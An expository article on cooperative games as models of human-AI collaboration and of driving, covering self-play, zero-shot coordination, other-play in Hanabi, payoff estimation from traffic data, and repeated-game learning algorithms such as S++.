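# Cooperative games as models of human-AI collaboration and of driving among people

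## Why cooperating is a different problem from competing

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Its models, called games, range from a single choice between two buttons to chess, poker or the traffic at a junction. In ordinary usage, a cooperative game is one in which the players can all do better by acting together. (Economists also use the phrase for the theory of coalitions that can sign binding agreements, which is a separate subject.) To test how well an AI system works with people, researchers often have them play a cooperative game together, because the rules fix what each side can do and the score measures what each side gets. Engineers apply the same models to cars that must merge, cross and give way among human drivers.

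Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) observed in *Cooperating with machines* that, since Alan Turing's time, people have often measured technical progress by machines' ability to beat humans at chess, poker or Go. Encounters where the two sides' preferences are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed had received less attention. AI's victories at chess and Go depend on a mathematical property of two-player contests. Cooperative games lack that property, so a training method that produces winning players in those contests can produce poor teammates.

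### Agents, payoffs and equilibria

An agent is anything that chooses actions in a game or on a road, such as a person, a program or a vehicle. Its payoff is the number it receives at the end, which may stand for points, money or minutes saved. Computer scientists usually call this the "reward". A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance, such as playing rock, paper or scissors a third of the time each. The standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), calls a strategy a "policy".

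In a one-shot game, the players choose once. In a repeated game, they play the same game round after round, so a strategy can depend on what happened earlier. A player using tit-for-tat, a famous example, cooperates if the partner cooperated in the previous round and defects if the partner defected. Players who know which round is the last may behave differently as it approaches, so theorists often suppose that every round has some fixed chance of being the last.

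A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. The definition requires only stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

Most of the programs discussed below learn their strategies through reinforcement learning. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of them. It needs another player to practise with, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. This kind of training is called self-play.

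Games differ in how the players' payoffs relate. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward, so the only difficulty is coordinating their actions. Mixed-motive games lie between the two, since players can gain together but each may also gain at another's expense.

### Three games in numbers

Three small games recur throughout research on cooperation. The payoffs below come from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), in which people played each game once and each point was worth two US cents. Both players choose at the same time without talking. In each cell, the first number is your payoff and the second is your partner's.

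| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| You defect | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, you earn 30 points more by defecting, whatever your partner does. If your partner cooperates, you get 100 instead of 70, and if your partner defects, you get 30 instead of 0. Your partner has the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both of you to defect and get 30 points each, although you would each get 70 if you both cooperated.

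| Chicken | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| You defect | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, and a crash ruins both. Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, which means pushing on if the other will yield and yielding for 20 points if the other will push on. The game therefore has two equilibria in which only one player yields, and each player prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player cooperates (yields) with probability 0.4 and averages 40 points. Both players then defect in 36 per cent of encounters (0.6 times 0.6) and get nothing.

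| Stag Hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 100, 100 | 0, 50 |
| You defect | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A hare is worth 50 points for certain, while the stag is worth 100 to each hunter, but only if both hunt it. Defecting against a cooperative partner gets you 50 points less than cooperating, so there is no temptation to cheat. The difficulty is trust, because hunting the stag is the better choice only if you think your partner is more than 50% likely to join you. Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are equilibria. The Stag Hunt is not strictly a common-interest game, because the players' payoffs differ when their choices differ, but both players rank the same outcome first.

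Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma can make cooperation stable even among selfish players. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that your partner cooperates until you first defect and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 70/(1 − *p*) to you on average. Defecting at once is worth 100 now and 30 in every later round, or 100 + 30*p*/(1 − *p*) on average. Cooperating is at least as good when *p* is 3/7 (about 0.43) or higher. General results of this kind are called folk theorems. As Albrecht and colleagues explain, if players care enough about the future, an equilibrium can support any feasible division of payoffs that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. A repeated game can therefore have an enormous number of equilibria, including permanent mutual defection.

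### Why self-play is enough in a contest

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability averages exactly 0 against any opponent, whether a world champion or someone who only plays rock. The player can guarantee this average without knowing anything about the opponent.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium strategy. His minimax theorem, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates, equates the largest average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent with the smallest average payoff to which the opponent can hold that player. This payoff is the value of the game, *v*. If *s* is an equilibrium strategy, and R(*s*, *t*) is the average payoff it earns against an opposing strategy *t*, then R(*s*, *t*) ≥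 *v* for every *t*. This is because the opponent at equilibrium is already maximizing their own payoff, which in a zero-sum game means minimizing the player's, so no other opposing strategy can reduce it further.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small competitive game in which a program moves and then a person replies. The program assumes the person will make the best possible reply, and chooses a move that would then earn it 3 points. The person makes a mistake, and the program gets 7.

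Self-play exploits this. An agent that practises against its own copy keeps finding and fixing weaknesses in its play. If this process converges, it reaches an equilibrium, and the guarantee then covers opponents the agent has never met. Nobody has to collect records of human games or study how humans think. Self-play is also quick. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in days, while people need years of study to reach that level, if they reach it at all.

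Even when a zero-sum game has several equilibria, their strategies are interchangeable. If one player takes a strategy from one equilibrium and the opponent takes a strategy from another, the pair still forms an equilibrium with the same value. Two laboratories that train separately therefore need not worry about which equilibrium the other found.

Even here, the guarantee only sets a minimum result. A player who randomises evenly at rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the pattern would win every round. Two agents that keep adapting to each other may also cycle through strategies without settling. And the argument requires exactly two players, since with three, two of them can usually gain by siding against the other. Still, the theory supported the engineers' approach to chess, Go and two-player poker.

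### Why it fails when the players must cooperate

Carroll and colleagues also drew a cooperative version of their contest, in which the program and the person receive the same payoff. The program chooses the branch that offers 8 because it assumes the person will then choose correctly. The person chooses wrong and both get 1, the worst outcome available. In the contest, the person's mistake helped the program, but here it hurts them both, and the program made the loss larger by planning for a perfect partner.

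Cooperation can fail even when neither player makes a mistake. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. "Both A" is an equilibrium, and so is "both B". An agent that learns by self-play will find one of them and score a perfect 10 with its copy, and so will a rival laboratory's agent. If one has learned A and the other B, they score nothing together, though neither has a flaw that its own training could have revealed. Equilibrium strategies are no longer interchangeable, so playing one no longer guarantees a good score. It earns 10 only if the partner plays the other half of the same equilibrium.

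Each solution is a convention, one of several ways of acting together that work equally well, but only if everyone follows the same one. For example, cars can be driven equally well on the left or the right, but even someone who has perfected driving on the left is dangerous doing it in France, where everyone else drives on the right.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, examines the common shortcut of treating all players in a common-interest game as a single decision-maker because they share one reward. The shortcut is correct when a central planner controls every player's actions. It is wrong for separate agents because it preserves the best achievable score but loses the information about which of several best joint actions each agent will pick.

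When one equilibrium is better than another, players learning by trial and error can also settle on the worse one. Albrecht and colleagues use a Stag Hunt in which two players get 4 points each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt the hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Early in training, both learners act nearly at random. Against a random partner, hunting the stag averages 2 points and hunting the hare 2.5, so both learners shift towards the hare, which makes the stag an even worse choice. They can end up with 2 points each, although hunting the stag together would give them 4 each.

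### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple game. Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter. In the game, you and a stranger must each pull one of ten identical, unlabeled levers without talking. If you pull the same one, you each get 1 point; otherwise you both get nothing. You can only guess, so your expected payoff is 1/10.

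Lowering one lever's prize from 1 to 0.9 can help you both, because it makes that lever unique. The nine levers that still pay 1 are indistinguishable, so if you and the stranger each pick one of them at random, you match one time in nine and get about 0.11 on average. If you both reason this way, you both pull the 0.9 lever and get 0.9 for certain, roughly eight times as much.

An agent trained by self-play will not choose the 0.9-point lever. Its partner is a copy of itself, so the two can settle on, say, the fourth lever and earn the full 1 point every time. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random starting points. The self-play agents reached 1.0 in training but failed entirely to coordinate with self-play agents that had trained separately.

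Their remedy, other-play, changes the training partner. The agent still practises with its own strategy, but in each episode the computer randomly relabels whatever the rules treat as equivalent, so the agent's fourth lever may be its partner's seventh. Always choosing the fourth lever now scores 1/9 on average, while choosing the lever with the lower reward works however the levers are relabelled. The agent therefore learns the strategy that scores best with a partner whose choices among equivalent options it can't predict.

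Pulling the odd lever scores 0.9 only if the stranger reasons the same way, and it scores zero if the stranger pulls one of the other nine. Hu and colleagues prove that if everyone who builds agents adopts other-play, none of them can do better by switching to another learning rule. The proof assumes that actions have no labels, but for people they nearly always do. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who have lost each other in New York City would go to meet. People can answer because shared experience makes some places stand out, and that experience appears nowhere in the rules. Ten real levers in a row also have a first and a last, which stand out in the same way. There is a mathematical gap too, because several different strategies can be equally good by the other-play standard, so two agents may still choose differently. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for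 Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), a follow-up, points this out and adds a rule for breaking such ties consistently.

The same thing happens in Hanabi, a more complex game than the ten levers, in which teammates see everyone's cards except their own and share information through a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with an established self-play method, then tested them in cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately. The agents averaged 23.97 out of a possible 25 with copies of themselves, but 2.52 with each other. In one case, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the cross-play average to 15.32 and left the score with copies almost unchanged. Adding a training task in which the agent predicts which of its cards are playable raised the cross-play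 average further, to 22.07.

The best other-play agent also did better with people than a leading self-play agent did. Twenty members of a board-game club, none of them experts, each played one game with each agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and they lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the first and 85 per cent with the second. The sample is small. Other-play agents still scored well above 15.75 when playing with one another, so robustness to relabelling only partly prepares an agent for a human partner. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents also do badly with people in a kitchen game based on Overcooked.

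Language models show a version of the problem in mixed-motive games. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The three larger models always cooperated with their own copies and with each other. Each ended in mutual defection when paired with the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter model that tends to defect. Defecting is a sensible response to a defector, but it means that a model's perfect record with copies revealed little about how it would play with other partners. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), which still uses Chicken and the Stag Hunt as test games, describes a learning agent whose behavior also depends on its partner. The agent reciprocates cooperation with its own copy, but it coaxes a simpler learner into cooperating more and then exploits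 it.

### The call for a change of subject

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), mainly from DeepMind and the University of Oxford, ask the field to shift its emphasis toward cooperation. They accept that two-player zero-sum games were a productive place to begin, because a computer can solve small ones efficiently and the solutions are interchangeable and carry worst-case guarantees. But they object that such games are rare and give an agent no opportunity to learn how to cooperate.

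Pure conflict is rare among games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. There are 144 distinct games of this kind, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count is weak evidence about how often each kind of game occurs in life, and Dafoe and colleagues say they believe, rather than show, that pure conflict is also rare in the real world. They also sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted citations. Work on pure conflict received around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning, against 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. They describe the sorting as rough, and even the higher figure is a minority, but the difference does suggest that researchers who build learning agents studied contests more than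 those in neighbouring fields did.

Dafoe and colleagues' leading example is the self-driving car, which meets nearly every kind of cooperation problem in one journey. It has to understand other road users, including which side of the road they drive on and whether a pedestrian with a phone has seen it. It has to communicate, both to follow a police officer's wave through a junction and to show that it is standing in a narrow car park only because someone ahead is about to pull out. Commitment matters when the car wants to cross several lanes, because another driver may be happy to open a gap provided the car keeps moving across and does not stay in it. Dafoe and colleagues also include institutions, such as a road-pricing scheme that would leave most drivers better off than their uncoordinated choices do. Skill at a competitive game such as Go does not directly help with any of these problems.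 They also note that self-driving cars which performed well among other automated vehicles have struggled with assertive human drivers, who inch forward at junctions.

Hu and colleagues also had self-driving cars in mind. Cars from different manufacturers are trained separately but must deal with each other in unfamiliar traffic every day. They face the same problem as the players in the lever game, but a failure to coordinate has more serious consequences.

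Dafoe and colleagues also argue for acting soon, because cooperation relies on vocabularies, precedents and protocols that become hard to change once people and machines depend on them. A poor convention adopted early may last. Dafoe and several co-authors repeated the appeal in a 2021 commentary in *Nature*. The University of Waterloo, where one of them works, summarised it as a call for more research on cooperative games, on norms, and on tools that help people cooperate.

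### What contests still teach

Competitive training can still be useful. Dafoe and colleagues themselves point to counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique from poker research in which a program repeatedly calculates how much better it would have done with another action and adjusts accordingly. Other researchers later used it to improve results in mixed-motive games. But when Crandall and colleagues compared 25 existing algorithms across a wide range of repeated two-player games, those built on minimising regret performed poorly.

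Language models provide a stronger case. *SPIRAL* (2025) showed that a model gets better at unrelated reasoning tasks by playing simple zero-sum text games against itself. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method by having a language model invent new games, which other programs checked for errors. A small model initially averaged 45.5 per cent on thirteen tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. After training on a larger model's self-play games, it averaged 62.5 per cent, and its own self-play raised that to 64.9.

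The same amount of ordinary reasoning material from the same larger model brought the average to 60.8, so much of the gain did not need games. The contests added a few points beyond that, which is worth having in a field where such points are hard to gain, but the skill they improved was solving problems alone. A good partner needs that skill, and the self-play agents in Hanabi had plenty of it, scoring nearly 24 points out of 25 with copies of themselves. However, they could not tell which convention a partner was following.

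Hanabi and the lever game are also extreme cases, because their players have identical interests, while real encounters usually contain some conflict. Albrecht and colleagues class driving as mixed-motive, since everyone on the road wants to avoid a collision but also wants to arrive soon. In the lever game, any convention benefits both players equally. In Chicken, the player who goes first gets 100 points and the other gets 20, so the players have to settle who benefits as well as how to coordinate. An agent that cooperates unconditionally will avoid every crash, but it will get only 20 points whenever its partner has noticed that it always yields.

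## Choosing the game that matches a real encounter

Someone who builds an AI partner must decide which game describes the situation it will face, such as two cooks sharing a kitchen or a car joining a highway. A wrong choice affects both the training and the tests. For example, a program that learned to trust its partner completely in a common-interest game would be easy to exploit in a negotiation.

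Some situations don't need a game. In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) reserve the word "interaction" for cases where at least two road users adjust to the possibility that both mean to occupy the same space at the same time. If a pedestrian waits for a passing car and the driver changes nothing, only the pedestrian has adapted, so a forecast of the car's path is enough. When both sides adapt, six questions help narrow down the choice of game.

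### Six questions

The first question is whether the parties share one reward. Two cooks scored only on the number of dishes they serve together do, so they are playing a common-interest game. A negotiation assistant shares an aim with its user but not with the other side, so the answer depends on who counts as a player. Driving is a mixed-motive game, in which the parties' interests only partly align. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023), which models left turns across oncoming traffic, describes drivers as most often combining their own reward with the group's. In *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise models that treat drivers as either purely cooperative or purely competitive. They cite field experiments in which cooperative driving schemes became up to 14 per cent less efficient in traffic that included human drivers.

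If the rewards differ, the choice of game depends on what each side could gain by exploiting the other. If defecting on a cooperative partner gains nothing, the Stag Hunt may fit. If it gains something, the choice between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken depends on whether the best reply to a defector is to defect too or to give way. A highway merge resembles Chicken, because a driver who closes the gap gains a few seconds if the merging driver brakes, and both lose heavily if neither gives way. A congested road is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Each commuter gains by driving at rush hour but slightly delays everyone else, so all of them may end up slower than if some had travelled at another time.

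A payoff table is worth checking for the conflict it is meant to describe. Lin and Tian's (2025) survey, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, gives an example of a merge in which vehicle A gets 2 or 5 points for yielding and 1 or 3 for accelerating, depending on whether the other car merges early or late. Yielding is better in both cases, so vehicle A has no dilemma. Lin and Tian note that such dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

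Whether the parties will meet again affects how much a threat or a promise is worth. Kitchen partners usually fill many orders together, and two firms may negotiate every year. Two drivers at a four-way stop will probably never see each other again. Commuters share a road every day, but with so many others that nobody can pick out the driver who pushed in last week.

The choice of game depends partly on whether the players can signal to each other. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly change anyone's payoff and bind nobody. A cook can believe a partner who offers to fetch the onions, because both want the dish finished, but a negotiator has good reason to doubt a "final offer". Drivers signal largely by moving. Markkula and colleagues note that slowing down both makes room and shows an intention to yield. Explicit signals can be less clear. In their review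 of earlier observations, Markkula and colleagues list flashing headlights both as a way of yielding and as a way of announcing that one will go first.

People on the road seldom know each other's payoffs. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an automated vehicle cannot directly observe other road users' intentions or goals and must infer them from movement, context and traffic rules. A Bayesian game can model this uncertainty. Each player assigns probabilities to the kinds of partner it may be facing and revises them as it learns more. Lin and Tian report that researchers often use Bayesian games for merging. Another common choice is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move. Negotiators are also uncertain about each other's payoffs,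 partly because each side gains by hiding the worst terms it would accept.

The last question is how many players are involved. Two players can watch and respond to each other. In a roundabout, the players change as cars enter and leave. On a congested road there are thousands of players, so one driver's restraint makes no visible difference. The remedy there is usually an institution such as a toll.

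| Question | Cooking task | Negotiation assistant | Highway merge | Four-way stop | Congested road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward? | Yes | With its user only | Only in avoiding a crash | Only in avoiding a crash | No |
| Can one side exploit the other? | No | Yes | Yes, by forcing in or closing the gap | Yes, by going out of turn | Yes, by adding to the delay |
| Will they meet again? | Usually, over many orders | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Daily, but as a crowd |
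| Can they signal? | Yes, and believably | Yes, mostly by cheap talk | By indicator, speed and position | By waving or edging forward | Hardly |
| Are payoffs known? | Yes | No, each side hides them | Partly | Partly | Only on average |
| How many? | Usually two | Two sides | Usually two | Two to four | Thousands |
| Game that fits | Common-interest game | Bargaining with hidden payoffs | Chicken over several moves | Chicken with a rule for who goes first | Prisoner's Dilemma with many players |

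The game that fits an encounter can change with the technology. Lin and Tian treat a merge as a coalition game with a shared payoff if the cars can exchange messages and coordinate.

### Two cars and a single lane

Suppose two cars meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one to pass. The invented figures below show each car's loss in seconds, with yours first. A crash counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds for each car.

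| Seconds lost | Other car waits | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 10, 10 | 5, 0 |
| You go | 0, 5 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a version of Chicken. Without a convention, nothing distinguishes the two cars, so suppose each goes with the same probability *p*. On average, you lose 1,000*p* seconds if you go and 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 5*p*, seconds if you wait. In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise you would always choose the option that loses less time. That gives *p* = 10/1,005, or about 1 per cent, and each car loses 9.95 seconds on average. Both cars wait in 98 per cent of encounters, and they crash in about one in 10,000.

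With a rule such as "the car travelling uphill goes first", one car loses nothing and the other loses 5 seconds, so a driver who is equally often on either side loses 2.5 seconds on average. Nobody has to enforce the rule, because a driver who breaks it alone loses more time. The car that should wait would lose 1,000 seconds instead of 5, and the car that should go would lose 10 instead of nothing.

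Drivers need the rule even when each cares as much about the other's loss as about their own. If they can't tell which of them should go, the best probability of going for both to use is about 0.75 per cent, and each still loses 9.94 seconds. Making the crash a thousand times worse hardly changes the delay, because both cars were already waiting almost every time. Caution on both sides is therefore not enough for cooperation, which requires one driver to go and both to know which one.

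They also need to be confident about it. With these figures, the car with priority should go only if its driver is about 99 per cent sure that the other will wait, so a clear signal is useful even where a rule exists. Some engineers penalise mutual hesitation in their models. The merging model in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) penalises excessive passive braking, as well as cases where both cars accelerate.

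### Estimating the payoffs from real traffic

Traffic researchers classify such encounters partly by geometry. Markkula and colleagues call them space-sharing conflicts and distinguish five prototypes by how the road users approach the contested space. These prototypes cover all 21 road-user collision scenarios in an existing crash typology. In game-theoretic studies, the payoff very often depends on who passes first.

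Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, instead classify behavior by right of way. A road user who has it may claim it or give it up, one who lacks it may respect or violate it, and either may then respond to the other or carry on regardless. Following the rule can end the encounter in one round. Otherwise the game continues, sometimes through a deadlock in which both stop. They also used two popular game-theoretic models to simulate 1,250 encounters between a pedestrian with right of way and a turning car. Under both models, the pedestrian and the car frequently waited for each other. The ideal outcome, in which the pedestrian walks and the car waits, occurred in about 30 per cent of encounters under one model and less than 10 per cent under the other.

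A developer needs realistic payoffs to use any of these models. Recordings don't show payoffs directly, but researchers can work out which ones would make the drivers' choices sensible. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, did this for 1,667 encounters at an intersection, 2,441 at roundabouts and 288 at crosswalks. They scored each option for safety and for progress, then looked for weights under which the driver's choice was the best. In their example, a driver who waits to turn right gets 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while one who turns in front of an oncoming car that is speeding up gets −0.9 and 1. Waiting is better for a driver who puts at least 39 per cent of the weight on safety.

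The estimated weights clustered towards the extremes, which Sarkar and colleagues interpret as drivers mostly attending to one aim at a time. But the method encourages this result. A single choice is compatible with a range of weights, and the procedure picks the weight that gives the choice its highest score, so it would record the waiting driver as caring only about safety. It also found suitable weights for every encounter, so the perfect fit is not evidence for the model. A better test is predicting drivers' choices in encounters held back from the estimation, where the fitted weights did better than equal weights whichever game model the researchers used. A model in which drivers always wait for others predicted poorly.

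The order of moves also varies. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) extracted almost 11,900 encounters from six collections of recorded driving and timed when each vehicle departed from its expected speed. They called these changes concurrent, as in a simultaneous game, if they came within 0.4 seconds of each other, and sequential if one vehicle clearly changed first. In one collection, 59 per cent of merges were concurrent and 37 per cent sequential, compared with 44 and 49 per cent of encounters where the vehicles' paths crossed. In sequential encounters, the order more often stayed the same, as in a leader-follower game, than alternated. But the vehicle that changed second was not always responding to the first, so timing alone can't identify the game.

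In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether drivers act as a team. They fitted three versions of one model to 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. In the independent version, each driver plans around a fixed forecast of the others. In the cooperative version, all drivers minimise their combined cost. In the game version, each driver minimises their own cost and expects the others to do the same. Given only the vehicles' routes, the game version predicted their positions with an average error of 7.45 metres, compared with 7.78 for the independent version and 7.77 for the cooperative one.

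The game's advantage was small, but it was larger for vehicles that had another vehicle to deal with (more than 0.4 metres) than for the rest (at most 0.15 metres). When the researchers also supplied each vehicle's end location, the three versions did not differ reliably. The larger advantage for interacting vehicles is modest evidence that drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own aims, as they would in a mixed-motive game.

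The Washington recordings contain little information about how strongly drivers want to avoid a near miss, because the drivers rarely came close enough for it to matter. When Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 tighter encounters with typical fitted values, 43 per cent ended in a collision. To bring this to zero, they had to set the weight on avoiding conflicts by hand and add a stiffer penalty for contact. In Chicken, players yield only to avoid a crash, but ordinary driving data provide less information about the crash payoff than about any other.

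An experiment can create the close encounters that recordings lack, but it has to keep them safe. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a small automated vehicle that used game theory to decide when to slow down. They modelled each crossing as a series of Chicken games, one at every step. As the model predicts, pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer. But the model best fitted their behavior when a collision was counted as only as bad as a 3-second delay.

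The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second and carried a passenger who could stop it at any time. Three crossings ended in emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been testing that passenger. If you replace 1,000 seconds with 3 in the single-lane example, going becomes the better choice whatever the other car does, and the game is no longer Chicken. The danger people believe they are in is the payoff that governs their behavior, so an encounter with a vehicle that everyone knows to be harmless is a different game.

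### Partners who meet only once

The main objection to using cooperative games as models of traffic is that drivers mostly meet once, while partners in laboratory studies often play the same game together for 50 rounds. Repetition can make cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but strangers who cooperate at a junction can't be counting on each other to return the favor. They must be cooperating because of norms, law or, for automated cars, the reputation of the fleet.

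Many encounters don't require a favor, though. The rule in the single-lane example works between strangers because neither gains by breaking it. The objection is stronger where a driver does gain by breaking a rule, as when one cuts in knowing that the car behind will brake. One-shot experiments, such as those by Karpus and colleagues, also match a junction more closely than experiments run over 50 rounds.

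A single encounter can also contain several rounds. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) models one lane change as a series of rounds in which the driver behind can yield or block. A driver who blocks at first may yield a second later, so the drivers have some chance to respond to each other. But the game ends when the cars part, and the other driver can no longer retaliate against whoever got ahead.

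Law changes the payoffs of an encounter. Sarkar and colleagues represented the law in their simulations by deducting 0.25 from the safety score of anyone who violated the right of way. Norms are harder to quantify. Markkula and colleagues note that drivers thank each other by raising a hand or switching on their hazard lights, even though they gain nothing by thanking a stranger they will never meet again. The researchers draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who argued that people follow many rituals of courtesy without calculating the benefit.

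Norms and law don't cover every encounter between drivers. Dafoe and colleagues describe a driver who blocks the cars behind while waiting for a parking space. The driver would let them pass if their drivers could promise not to take the space. Strangers in cars have no way to make such a promise binding, so everyone may have to wait.

A fleet of automated cars is different because it plays repeatedly even if each human driver does not. Its cars run similar software and are often easy to recognise, so someone who has met ten of them can guess how the eleventh will behave. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites field data showing that people leave shorter gaps behind automated vehicles than behind human-driven ones. Drivers may have learned how these vehicles behave, but the review also cites a researcher who attributes such reactions to trust in the technology rather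 than to how the vehicles drive.

A reputation for yielding can also work against the fleet. Soni and Fox warn that if a vehicle always yields, pedestrians learn to step in front of it every time, until it can't move forward. The developer therefore has to choose a yielding policy with thousands of later encounters in mind, while the pedestrian may be thinking only of the current one.

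## Building a partner when interests partly conflict

In a mixed-motive game, an agent has to avoid being exploited without provoking constant conflict, and it usually doesn't know what kind of partner it has. Jacob Crandall, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, has worked on this problem with colleagues for more than a decade. They mostly study repeated games, in which an agent can learn about its partner during play. When the partner is a person, the agent has to learn within a few dozen rounds, because hardly anyone will play thousands.

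### People and programs in 2014

*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) compared people with two learning programs. The 58 participants, almost all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played four games for 50 to 57 rounds each. Two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. The third, Shapley's Game, is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which players average a third of a point each if both choose at random, but half a point if they take turns winning. The researchers designed the fourth, Chaos, so that the right action would not be obvious. Participants saw both players' payoffs but did not know when the game would end or whether they were playing a person or a program. They earned between $5 and $15, depending on their scores.

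The older program recorded how its partner tended to respond to the previous round and calculated the best reply. The newer one, S++, switched between ready-made strategies. Pairs of S++ programs clearly earned more than pairs of people in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chaos, where people often failed to find a compromise. In Chicken, each copy of S++ began by trying to force the other to yield, and some pairs took more than 50 rounds before both settled on yielding. With human partners, S++ earned about as much as people did with each other, and the older program earned less.

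Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded that programs were catching up with people. But in an initial study of the same design, Crandall and colleagues found that S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. The two findings are compatible because people also failed to cooperate consistently with each other in these games, where players could not talk. A program could therefore match people without cooperating consistently.

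### Twenty-five algorithms and 144 games

In their 2018 paper, Crandall and colleagues checked whether any existing algorithm was a better starting point. They took 25 algorithms from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science and had them play each other in all 144 types of two-by-two game, for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures at each game length, which gave each algorithm 18 rankings. Three measures were based directly on payoffs: an algorithm's average across all games and partners, the share of partners against which it earned more than any rival, and its worst relative result. The fourth was how common the algorithm became in a simulated population where successful algorithms spread over 10,000 generations. The last two were results in elimination tournaments.

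| Algorithm | How it works | Mean rank | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | Switches between many strategies | 1.2 | 1, 2 |
| Manipulator | Tries three strategies in a fixed order | 3.7 | 2, 8 |
| Bully | Demands the deal that favours it most and punishes refusal | 4.8 | 1, 20 |
| Generalised tit-for-tat | Offers a fair deal and punishes refusal | 15.3 | 8, 23 |
| Exp3 | Minimises regret | 17.2 | 6, 25 |
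| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats an action that paid well and otherwise changes it | 17.6 | 9, 25 |
| Random | Chooses at random | 24.4 | 23, 25 |

Tit-for-tat does well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it keeps retaliating against a partner who always pushes on, even though yielding would give it a higher payoff. It never adapts to what it has seen, which is a greater disadvantage in longer games. The generalised version ranked 11th by average payoff in games of 100 rounds and 22nd in games of 50,000.

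The regret-minimising methods failed for another reason, which is that a strategy can have no regret and still earn little. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Regret is the gap between what you earned and what your best strategy would have earned against the same moves by your partner. Suppose each player earns 0.6 from mutual cooperation and 0.2 from mutual defection, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player nothing. You play 20 rounds against tit-for-tat. If you always cooperate, you average 0.6. Your partner also cooperated every time, so defecting against those same moves would have earned you 1, and your regret is 0.4 a round. If you always defect, you earn 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 19, an average of 0.24. Your regret is zero because defecting was the best reply to every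 move your partner made.

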